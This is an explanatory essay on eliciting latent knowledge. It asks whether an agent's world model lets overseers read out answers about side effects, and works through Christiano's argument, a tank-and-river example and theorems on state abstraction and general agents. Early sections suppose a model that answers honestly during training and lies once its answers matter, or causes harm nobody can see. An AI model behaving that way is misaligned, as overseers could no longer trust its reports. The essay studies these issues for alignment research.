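# What an AI agent's world model leaves out, and whether the agent can answer its overseers' questions

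## The argument that honest answers come free

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals or earn reward, such as a program that trades shares, a warehouse robot, or a language model that repairs code. An overseer is the person or system that questions the agent and judges what it does. Overseers often ask about things the agent may know better than they do, such as whether a plan will work or what damage a job has caused. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, hope that a capable agent can answer such questions with almost no extra work, because it had to work out the answers to act. The main objection is that an agent only has to work out what matters for its own choices, and overseers also ask about many other things.

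The standard vocabulary for agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from trial and reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a loop. The world is in some state, which the agent may see only in part. The agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the action affects how the state changes. A policy is a rule that maps the agent's observations and actions so far, and its task if it has one, to an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Reward is a number that scores each state and action for the task. The agent's objective is a policy that gives the highest total reward on average.

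"World model" is a looser term, which researchers have used for video generators, learned simulators and much else. Zhu defines it broadly to include any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Prediction is the part that matters for oversight, so here a world model means whatever inside an agent lets it predict how the world will respond to actions. It may be a separate component that the agent uses when it plans, or it may be implicit in the network that picks the actions.

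A readout is an answer an agent gives by translating something it already represents, with little further computation. A car's navigation system has to estimate each route's travel time to choose the fastest, so the arrival time it displays is a readout. The number of schools along the route is not a readout, even if the map marks every school, because the system would still have to count them.

### The premises and their sources

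The free-readout argument has three premises:

1. An agent that acts well has accurate beliefs about whatever affects how its actions turn out.
2. The agent has already computed those beliefs by the time it acts, since it chose its action on the strength of them.
3. Reporting an existing belief takes only a translation from the agent's internal format into language, and this is cheap next to the work of forming the belief.

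If all three hold, an overseer who has paid for a competent agent has paid for most of an honest one.

An early version of the reasoning appears in a 2017 online discussion, *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with broad human-level abilities). The post concerns alignment schemes that train many models to predict human answers and need at least one to be a good, honest predictor. A model with goals of its own could answer honestly throughout training, when little depends on its answers, and begin to lie once people use them for important decisions. The author guessed how many models one would have to train before one happened to have a goal compatible with honesty, based on how common the concept of honesty might be in a mind. Perhaps 10% of human concepts are social, 5% of those concern cooperation, and honesty is 5% of cooperation,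 which makes it one concept in 4,000. The share would be smaller for an AI that gives only 3% of its conceptual vocabulary to human concepts. The author admitted to making up many of the numbers, and tentatively concluded that the rarity of honest models was no fundamental obstacle for someone willing to gather millions of data points from people.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that the scheme needs a system that keeps making accurate predictions, and that looking for honesty was a mistake. A model can predict accurately without any concept of cooperating with people. Even a malicious agent has to reason about the correct prediction, which it needs to gain influence. In Christiano's words, the agent "is already using the desired concept instrumentally". The malicious agent therefore contains the honest one, which does the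 same reasoning but stops at the correct prediction instead of going on to work out how to exploit it.

Christiano also sketched why the honest version might be simpler. If a model has one adjustable parameter for each step of its computation, as a fully connected neural network does, removing the surplus steps leaves a model with fewer parameters. Christiano called the network "kind of a silly example" and suggested formalizing the argument as a warm-up. In the comment, Christiano claimed that the extracted piece's failures would not be malign, but did not claim that it would always be right.

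The remark is persuasive for the case Christiano had in mind, where the model must predict the answer to the overseer's question to get through training. Any model that succeeds, honest or not, therefore needs the answer. The reasoning does not apply to a question whose answer the malicious agent has no use for.

Christiano's 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the hope more fully. Suppose developers train one AI both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer all sorts of questions about current events and what other people are doing. For the question-answering, they train it only on questions that people can reliably answer. If the AI then buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell its overseers about the merger. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that the companies' executives have been in talks for a month,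 it should tell them about the talks too. The hope is that a simple translation from the AI's world model to ordinary language exists, and that training will find it. Christiano says a large fraction of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this from models that are smart enough.

Christiano was less sure of the third premise. An AI whose task already involves predicting people has machinery for working out what a person would say. It can reuse that machinery to produce answers that score well in training, but it may have to build new machinery to translate its own beliefs into answers.

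*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to train an AI to tell people what it knows, gives an example of such a translation. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its world model might record what is at every point in space, by coordinates, while its owner thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translation is then a short procedure that searches the coordinates for the diamond and checks which of the owner's descriptions fits its location. The hard part is inferring where the diamond has gone, and the AI already does that to make its predictions. But Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious upper bound on how complicated a translation could become. If a model tracks physical fields, the translation has to get from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it can count the people in a room.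 So the third premise can fail even for an agent that already has all the relevant beliefs.

### The objection

The hope, as its sources describe it, is restricted to knowledge the AI uses. In a 2021 post, Christiano asks that if the AI knows something and uses that knowledge to perform its task well, it should use the same knowledge to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues list several signs that a model really knows a fact, and some of them concern use. For instance, the best behaviour would be different if the fact were different, and some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, which improves the model's score. They do not offer these signs as necessary conditions for knowledge, but a fact that makes no difference to the agent's performance lacks the signs that concern use, so the case that honest answers about it come free is correspondingly weak.

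A decision-relevant variable is a feature of the world whose value can change which action is best for the agent's goals. The first premise covers only these variables. Leaving out other variables is normal for an agent and not a defect. Zhu points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and that what it should represent depends on what is useful for prediction and decisions. Overseers also care about side effects, which are changes the agent causes that are not part of its goal, and about consequences that arrive long after the agent has collected its reward.

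*Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) uses the example of the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out as people built things nearby. They were probably not thinking about the flower much, and nobody was plotting against it. An AI could do the same to people, and an overseer who read its every thought would find no plan to harm them.

One commenter, Buck, answered that overseers can simply ask. Buck argued that an AI strong enough to be dangerous should find it fairly easy to say whether people will be happy with the outcome of the action it has just proposed, so a wrong answer is probably deliberate. In reply, johnswentworth said that nobody knows how to train an AI to turn the literal meaning of a question into a query to its own world model, and that people overseeing something smarter than themselves will not know which questions to ask.

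Another commenter, Donald Hobson, challenged the objection's premise. He noted that AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent with unlimited computing power, tracks every consequence of its actions. A physical AI can only approximate this, but he argued that a smart one would track all the consequences that might be important, and human extinction could affect its goals in many ways. johnswentworth replied, "Lazy data structures", a programming term for structures whose entries are computed only when needed. Hobson thought this was not enough, because the AI must consider extinction to learn whether it matters to its goals, unless some very general rule of thumb happens to cover the case.

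Hobson has a point about new situations, where an agent cannot tell in advance which effects will later matter to its goals. But that doesn't mean the agent keeps its information about those effects up to date. It may check once that a variable has no bearing on its goals and never look at it again, or its training may have ruled the variable irrelevant before the agent took its first action. The check doesn't help an overseer who later asks for the variable's current value.

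### A tank and a river

A controller that keeps a water tank full illustrates the objection. At each step it reads the tank level and either pumps or waits, and its reward depends only on the level. A nearby river starts out clean, and each pumping action has a 0.3 probability of permanently polluting it. The river's condition never affects the tank, so it is not decision-relevant, and the best pumping rule can ignore it. The pollution matters to people downstream. It would also be relevant to the controller's decisions if it clogged the pump.

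Suppose the overseer asks how full the tank is. The controller uses the level at every step, so the agent already represents it. This is a stored answer, and the free-readout argument holds for it.

Suppose the controller has pumped five times and the overseer asks how likely it is that the river is still clean. Each pumping has a 0.7 chance of leaving a clean river clean, so the chance that it is still clean after five is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. To get that figure, the controller needs the pollution rule and a count of its pumpings. If it has both, the answer is derivable, meaning that it follows from what the controller represents but still has to be computed. If it lacks either, the answer is missing, and the controller can get it only through new observation or learning. If it knows the rule and remembers pumping at least once but has kept no count, it can say only that the chance is at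 most 0.7. If it has a complete log of its pumpings but doesn't know that pumping pollutes, it can't give that upper bound either.

Neither the rule nor the count helps to keep the tank full, so the reward gives the controller no reason to acquire them, though it may have them anyway. A controller built on a language model might know from its training text that pumps can foul rivers, and software commonly keeps logs. What an agent can derive therefore depends heavily on what it acquired for reasons unrelated to its present reward.

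The classes sort answers by where they come from, not by how hard they are to get. A missing answer can be easy to get if someone can walk to the river and look, which settles the question better than any calculation. Some derivable answers are far harder to get. Christiano and colleagues mention encrypted text, where recovering the original message would be prohibitively difficult for the AI even though it has the ciphertext.

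In the discussion of the chaff flower, a commenter called leogao similarly distinguished three kinds of harm that an AI does not intend. The AI may realize that its plan will kill people and not care. It may fail to realize this although it could have worked it out. Or it may have been unable to prevent the harm even by trying its hardest. Getting the AI to report what it knows protects people only against the first kind. The tank controller shows that the other two can occur with little malice or stupidity.

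### Honest and right

An agent can be honest and mistaken. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give formal definitions that keep honesty apart from truth. An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it states the value that Y actually has. It is honest if it states the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model, given what the agent has observed. In symbols, the answer y is honest if

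Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′,

where Pr_A stands for the probabilities in the agent's model.

A controller that knows the pollution rule and counts pumpings but cannot see the river would honestly answer "clean" after one pumping, since the chance of that is 0.7. After two, the chance is 0.49, so the honest answer is "polluted". After five, the controller still says "polluted" and is wrong about one time in six, even though it is being honest. A controller that put the risk at 0.01 per pumping would honestly answer "clean" after five and would usually be wrong, because honest answers reflect the errors in a world model as well as its knowledge.

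Friedl and colleagues observe that honesty, unlike truth, is always attainable, even for an agent with limited knowledge. This depends heavily on two of their assumptions. They assume that agents make the best possible use of their world models, so any answer that follows from the model is available at once, whether it is stored or has to be derived. They also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the world, so every question is about something the agent represents. A controller with no representation of the river violates the second assumption, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's world model. The natural answer, "I don't know", is honest, but the overseer learns nothing about the river from it.

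### How to tell the classes apart

An agent's behaviour alone is a poor guide to which class an answer belongs to. A controller that says it doesn't know about the river may lack the pollution rule, may have the rule but not have done the multiplication, or may be lying. Researchers therefore need several other kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs can establish which variables an agent must represent to reach a given level of performance, and which it can drop without loss. In trained neural networks, researchers can look for stored answers with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a fact from the network's internal activations. If an answer is derivable, the agent gets it wrong when it must reply at once but right when it has time to compute, without any new information. Experiments can also test whether training an agent on questions leads it to store answers that its task never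 required. Studies of people can help too, because people plan and search under similar pressures and experimenters can check afterwards what they left out. Investigators can also compare records of the side effects that deployed AI agents caused with what the agents foresaw or said when asked.

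## What an optimal agent can leave out of its model

Most proofs about what an agent can ignore concern the Markov decision process (MDP), a simple mathematical form of the reinforcement-learning loop. In an MDP, the agent sees the full state, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent therefore gains nothing from remembering how it reached the current state. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

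V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q*.

### Solving the tank

The water-tank example is an MDP with four states, because the tank is either full or empty and the river is either clean or polluted. At each step the controller can pump or wait. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that starts with a full tank. In this version, pumping subtracts 0.2 from the reward, which gives the controller a reason to wait. Pumping always leaves the tank full. If the controller waits, a full tank empties with probability 0.1 and an empty tank stays empty. Pumping still has a 0.3 chance of permanently polluting a clean river. The discount factor is 0.9.

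Consider the rule "pump when empty, wait when full". The values of a full and an empty tank under this rule satisfy two equations:

V(full) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(full) + 0.1 V(empty)]

V(empty) = −0.2 + 0.9 V(full)

The solution is about 9.01 for a full tank and 7.91 for an empty one. A rule is optimal if no single departure from it, in any state, improves on it. Pumping into a full tank is worth 1 − 0.2 + 0.9 × 9.01, or about 8.91, which is less than 9.01. Waiting with an empty tank is worth 0.9 × 7.91, or about 7.12, which is less than 7.91. The river does not enter the calculation, so the rule is optimal whether the river is clean or polluted, and the controller can treat the four states as two, full and empty.

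Suppose the controller does exactly that and represents only the tank level. An overseer might hope to recover the river's condition with a cleverer decoder, meaning any procedure that turns the controller's internal state into an answer. No decoder can do it. If T is the tank level and D is any answer computed from T alone, then

Pr(polluted | T, D) = Pr(polluted | T).

The tank level alone does give a little evidence about the river, because an empty tank means that the controller did not pump in the last step. If the controller starts with a full tank and a clean river and follows its rule for 20 steps, the chance that the river is polluted is about 42% if the tank is then full and about 40% if it is empty. The controller cannot calculate these figures, because it has neither the pollution rule nor the number of steps. It therefore has no answer about the river, and training it to be more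 honest would not give it one.

### Five ways to merge states

A state abstraction groups states that the agent treats as the same. By the early 2000s researchers had proposed many conditions under which an agent could safely merge states. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts them into five kinds, from strict to loose. Any grouping that meets a stricter condition also meets the looser ones. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the definitions.

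The strictest kind is model-irrelevance. Two states s₁ and s₂ can go in the same group only if, for every action a and every group G,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Pr(next state in G | s₁, a) = Pr(next state in G | s₂, a).

An agent with such a grouping can predict its rewards, and its movements between groups, for any sequence of actions. The tank controller could work out how often the tank would run dry if it pumped only every tenth step, although it never plans to do so. But the condition only covers movements between groups. Whether the river is clean or polluted, a full tank earns the same reward and, for each action, has the same chance of being full at the next step. The two-state grouping therefore passes the strictest test on the ladder, and an agent can have an exact model in this sense but be unable to answer any question about the river.

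Q*-irrelevance requires only that Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action. It preserves how good each action is, but can lose what the action leads to. Imagine an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per day that is waiting for a customer to pay. One customer will pay $90 today and another will pay $100 tomorrow. Both debts are worth $90 to the agent, so if there is nothing to do except wait, it can merge the two states. It then knows what it is owed in present value but can't tell an overseer when the money will come, or how much. (Between these two kinds, the ladder has one that preserves action values for every policy the agent could follow on the merged states.)

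The next kind down keeps only the best action and that action's value. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compared it with its neighbours in a small grid world. The agent's state consisted of two coordinates, X and Y, a color, and a counter that it could raise from any square. Raising the counter always carried a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the color depended on the current color. Neither helped the agent reach its goal. The Q* grouping kept X, Y and the color, because the color affects the penalty for an available action, even though the agent has no reason to take it. The grouping that preserves only the best action and its value dropped the color. Without the color, the agent can't tell overseers how large the penalty for an alternative would have been, which they often ask. None of the groupings kept the counter because, like the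 river, it is something the agent can change but whose value doesn't affect reward.

π*-irrelevance, the loosest kind, requires only that the merged states share a best action. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, give an extreme case. An agent in a 3×3 grid earns a reward each time it enters the right-hand column from the middle one. Moving right is the best action everywhere, so the agent can merge all nine squares into one state and still act perfectly. But it no longer knows which column it is in, so it can't say whether its next move will earn a reward. If it averages over the squares, moving right seems to pay a third of the reward every time. A grouping with one state per column predicts every reward correctly. It also still works in a second task, where a different column pays and the agent has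 to know its column to tell left from right. The single-state grouping fails there.

An agent may need more information while it learns than it needs afterwards. In Walsh and colleagues' grid world, π*-irrelevance kept only X, but planning with X alone gave a worse policy than planning with the full state. The merged states can still hold the best policy, but an agent that plans or learns action values with them may settle on a worse one. An overseer asking about the discarded information might therefore have had more success earlier in training.

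### Models that are wrong without cost

A world model can also represent the river and get it wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when errors in a model make no difference to planning. Many planning methods start with a guess v about what each state is worth and improve it by looking one step ahead. For a policy π, that step is the Bellman operator:

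(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where A is the action that π chooses and S′ is the next state. Let T̃_π be the same calculation done with the agent's model in place of the real environment. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Adding policies or functions to the sets rules out more models. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies.

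The tank example has eight state-action pairs, and a full model needs three numbers for each. One is the probability that the tank will be full at the next step. The other two are the probabilities that the river will be polluted at that step if the tank is full and if it is empty. If 𝒱 contains only functions of the tank level, a value-equivalent model must get the first number right for all eight pairs, but the other 16 numbers can take any values. In such a model, pumping could clean the river. An overseer who used this model to answer a question about the river would get a definite but wrong answer, which is worse than being told that the agent doesn't know.

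Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, loosen the requirement so that a model only has to give the right long-run value for each policy in Π (ṽ_π = v_π). They prove that if a variable makes no difference to the value of any policy in Π, a model can give it arbitrary dynamics and still qualify. They also prove that if a model is right about the value of every policy, the best policy according to the model is also best in the environment.

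In the tank example, these two results apply to different sets of policies. One possible policy is "pump when empty, but never again once the river is polluted". If the tank is full, this policy is worth about 8.33 when the river is clean and 5.26 when it is polluted. A model can't calculate the 8.33 without the 0.3 chance of pollution. So a model has to be right about the river to value every policy correctly, and one that is wrong about the river can be relied on only for policies that ignore it. A controller that just keeps the tank full needs to evaluate only policies of that kind. If it also had to compare rules people had proposed for protecting the river, it would need to know how pumping affects the river.

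*Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (Alver and Precup, 2023) uses a weaker definition, which fits the single-purpose controller better. A model qualifies if planning with it produces a policy optimal in the real environment. A partial model covers only some of the environment's features, and a minimal one covers only those necessary and sufficient for optimal planning. In the paper's example, a squirrel has to reach a nut without being caught by a hawk. The minimal model contains the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction. It leaves out the weather, wind and clouds, though the squirrel can observe all of them.

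An agent loses no reward by leaving irrelevant variables out of its model, which follows almost directly from the definition. Alver and Precup also show that leaving them out has benefits. The computation in one round of a standard planning method grows with the square of the number of states, so dropping the river cuts the tank controller's computation per round to a quarter. Given a fixed amount of data, a smaller model also puts a tighter limit on how much the agent can lose through errors in its estimates. An agent with limited computing power and experience therefore has a positive reason to leave irrelevant variables out.

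### How the river becomes relevant

A variable can matter to the agent without appearing in its reward. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines relevance with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to whatever it directly influences. The agent keeps the variables with arrows into the reward, and the variables with arrows into those. In the tank example, the level has an arrow into the reward and another into its own next value. The river has an arrow only into its own next value, so the agent drops it.

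Now suppose an inspector watches the river. At each step while the river is polluted, the inspector has a 0.5 chance of permanently shutting off the pump just after the controller acts. The reward is the same as before, and the controller can see the river. The table gives Q* for each action while the pump still works.

| Tank | River | Wait, no inspector | Pump, no inspector | Wait, with inspector | Pump, with inspector |
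|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Clean | 9.01 | 8.91 | 8.42 | 7.66 |
| Full | Polluted | 9.01 | 8.91 | 5.68 | 5.76 |
| Empty | Clean | 7.12 | 7.91 | 5.99 | 6.66 |
| Empty | Polluted | 7.12 | 7.91 | 2.14 | 4.76 |

The river affects no figure until the inspector is added, and then it changes the best action when the tank is full. The controller should wait if the river is clean but pump if it is polluted, to make sure the tank is full when the inspector shuts the pump. No abstraction on the ladder can still merge the two full-tank states, so an optimal controller has to distinguish a clean river from a polluted one, and an overseer could hope to read out the river's condition.

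The inspection doesn't reduce the harm to the river, because the controller still pumps whenever the tank is empty and now also pumps more once the damage is done. If the inspection covers only oil, the controller has a reason to track oil but not anything else its pump releases.

The chain of causes can also be longer than a definition covers. If the model includes the pump's status as a separate variable, the river affects the pump's status, which affects the tank level, which affects the reward. Feng and colleagues' definition goes back only one step from the variables that directly affect the reward, so it includes the tank level and the pump's status but leaves out the river. Including the river requires applying the rule repeatedly until it adds no new variables.

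Donald Hobson's argument that a smart agent would track any consequence as large as human extinction depends on chains like these. Two things weaken the argument for smaller or later effects. One is discounting. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size. The other is that an agent can drop variables that matter only slightly. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists a limit on the resulting loss. If the action values of merged states differ by at most ε, the agent loses at most

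2ε R_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 200ε. So the guarantee is only useful when ε is very small, but it does mean that a variable doesn't have to be perfectly irrelevant for an agent to do well without it. A polluted river that very occasionally clogged the pump might still not be worth tracking.

### How much one policy reveals

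Another way to study what an agent needs to know is to measure how much its behaviour reveals about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) do this in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, for an environment with n states and m actions. They imagine an observer who knows the reward and considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. They prove that this observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment by learning which policy is optimal.

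An optimal policy can carry at most n log m bits of information about its environment, because a policy that picks one of m actions in each of n states is one of m^n possible policies. It remains to prove that none of this information is redundant. Given any two policies and an environment in which the first is optimal, swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where they differ makes the second optimal, because it now has the effects the first had before. The swap pairs up environments without changing their total volume, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of them. Harwood and colleagues also show that ties between policies are negligibly rare. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/m^n of their original volume. The result is the same for any reward that isn't constant, and for discounted, finite-horizon and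 average reward.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, specifying the optimal policy takes 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities, and describing them all to the nearest percentage point would take several thousand bits. An agent could therefore act optimally while its choices revealed around 1% of the information in that rough description.

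The theorem applies only when the reward depends on the state alone, which excludes the tank controller because pumping lowers its reward. The agent must also see the full state, and its policy must be exactly optimal, memoryless and deterministic. The prior need not be uniform, but it must treat the actions symmetrically, and real actions, such as pumping water and waiting, are rarely interchangeable.

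Under the uniform prior, the probability that a variable like the river has exactly no effect on the rest of the environment is also zero. The theorem therefore shows that one optimal policy reveals little about an environment even when almost every detail could have mattered. It doesn't measure how much an agent can save by ignoring irrelevant variables. It also covers only what an observer can learn from the policy, and the agent following that policy might have a complete model of the environment or just a table with 20 entries.

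### What trained agents actually drop

These results prove that a smaller model would be good enough, but training may not find it. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the most compressed abstraction is NP-hard, which means no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. So an agent can easily end up with distinctions it doesn't need.

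Many agents also learn their models in ways that have little to do with reward. Grimm and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the usual practice was to train a model to predict what happens next, whatever the agent would later use it for. A tank controller trained this way, with a camera pointing at the river, would be penalized for failing to predict the color of the water. Its model might then include the pollution even though its task didn't require it. Feng and colleagues' system instead learns a mask over the world model's internal variables. Training favors a mask that keeps only the variables needed to predict the task's rewards, and the policy doesn't see the rest. The design that predicts everything looks more useful to an overseer who wants to ask about side effects, though it uses capacity on details that don't help with the task.

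*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of both. It starts with a component that has learned to compress and reconstruct video frames without any information about reward. It leaves this component unchanged and sorts its output into four groups, according to whether the agent's actions affect a feature and whether the feature helps to predict reward. The river and most side effects belong in the group of features that the agent can affect but that have no bearing on reward. An overseer could at least look for them there, provided that the sorting is accurate and the video showed the damage.

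Researchers have to examine a particular agent, for instance with probes, to find out what it has kept. The case for leaving things out is strongest for agents with a single fixed task. In the grid from Lehnert and colleagues, the agent could forget its column only as long as the same column kept giving the reward. Theorems about agents that succeed at many different goals show that these agents need to know much more about their environments.

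## What broad competence forces an agent to model

Many agents have to pursue whatever goal a user sets, so they can't leave as much out of their world models as a controller that only fills a tank. Researchers have proved several theorems about how much such agents need to know, and these are the strongest theoretical reply to the objection that an agent has no reason to know what its overseers ask about.

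### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it controls, meaning that the two have the same structure. They concluded that good control requires a model.

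Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as the model. But the policy may take the same action in every state. If pumping costs nothing, a controller that always pumps will keep the tank full without ever reading its level. No rule is simpler, and under Conant and Ashby's interpretation this controller counts as a model of the tank.

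*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions other critics' objections to the theorem's loose definitions, and the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes the original paper's title and summary as misleading. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement. If an agent can keep itself or its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can always attribute beliefs to it that change consistently as new sensor readings arrive. These beliefs may be trivial. The controller that always pumps needs only the belief that the tank is full, and never has to revise it. The beliefs are also part of the observer's description of the agent, and another observer might attribute different ones, so an overseer who attributes beliefs to an agent in this way learns little new from it.

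### Goals that reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues prove a more useful result about goal-conditioned agents, whose policy takes the history and a goal as inputs. The environment is an MDP without a reward. A simple goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n simple goals in a fixed order, where n is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

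The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent:

Pr(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(best possible agent reaches the goal)

for every goal of depth up to n. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

In the proof, the agent chooses between goals whose odds of success depend on a single transition probability. In the tank example, suppose again that each pumping has a 0.3 chance of polluting a clean river, but that the river now recovers after a while. The controller has to pump ten times, each time with the tank full and the river clean. It can aim for the river to become polluted either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. If it waits, the goal is "at most k", and if it pumps, the goal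 is "more than k".

| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 3. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse alternative is much worse in every row. An overseer who sees only the first action for each k can therefore estimate the pollution probability as 0.3 by dividing the switching point by ten, the number of pumpings. The estimate is rough, because a perfect agent would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 50 pumpings it would switch at 15, which narrows the range to 0.29–0.31.

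The same method works for any transition. With N attempts, the goal has depth 2N + 1, because each attempt adds two simple goals and the first action adds one more. If the transition has probability p, the number of times it happens has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's switching point is within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the mean. Dividing by N, and writing N as (n − 1)/2, gives the bound on the error of the estimate p̂:

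|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The bound holds regardless of the agent's internal workings or training. It shrinks as the agent masters longer goals, and goal length can offset a high failure rate. For example, an agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 901 has the same bound as one with δ = 0.1 at depth 101.

### Rare events

With n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error is at most about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an agent that treats the transition as impossible.

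Such an agent would also make the right choices on these goals. An event with probability 0.01 has about a 61% chance of never happening in 50 attempts, so "at most k" is the better alternative for every k, including zero. It would also be the better alternative if the event were impossible. The bound falls below 0.01 only for goals deeper than about 221, and for a one-in-a-million event the required depth is about 2.2 million.

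Events that are rare at each step can still be likely in the long run. If a pump has a 1% chance of bursting each time it runs, it has a 63% chance of bursting at least once in 100 runs. An agent whose model left out bursts would estimate that chance as zero.

Other goals could expose the omission. Because δ is relative to the best possible agent, an agent that has to bring about one of two very unlikely outcomes must still pick the more likely one. But the proof doesn't use such goals, and designers have little reason to train an agent on them when the outcome is something like a burst pump.

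### Immediate goals and permanent changes

Richens and colleagues also prove that a myopic agent, whose goals concern only the state right after its first action, can be optimal for every such goal even though its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action makes the desired result most likely. If pumping is more likely than waiting to fill an empty tank, the agent should pump, whether pumping works 90% of the time or 2%.

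The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. If the actions differed slightly, one would be best, but knowing which one would still barely constrain the probabilities. An overseer could learn from a myopic agent's choices which of two actions was riskier, but not how risky either was.

The main theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is why the river in the example had to recover. If pollution is permanent, the river can go from clean to polluted only once, so the controller can't make ten attempts. Other goals might still reveal something, such as a choice between the river surviving k pumpings and not surviving them. But the theorem doesn't cover irreversible changes, which are often the side effects that overseers care about most.

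### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They then had the agents choose between goals such as a long run of successes and a long run of failures.

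At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. For comparison, if an action has five possible outcomes, their average probability is 0.2. Lengthening the goals to depth 600 only reduced the errors to 0.155 and 0.031, and most of the remaining error probably came from errors in the agents' own beliefs.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction method worked anyway, which is encouraging. However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each used an explicit world model to make its choices. The method had no access to that model, but it was recovering something the experimenters had built in. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent without an explicit model would form an implicit one.

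### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extended theorem requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for 50 attempts, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals with only two alternative sequences each are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as depth increases.

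Cifuentes also proves that the result holds for agents that can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to them. This extension is limited because the goals still refer to the hidden states. A blind controller can pump and wait at random until it has made its ten attempts, without knowing when it made them. Only its first action matters, and it has to know the odds to choose that action. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, a blind agent can be optimal with no model of the hidden states. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent that sees part of the state would need to know, and suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

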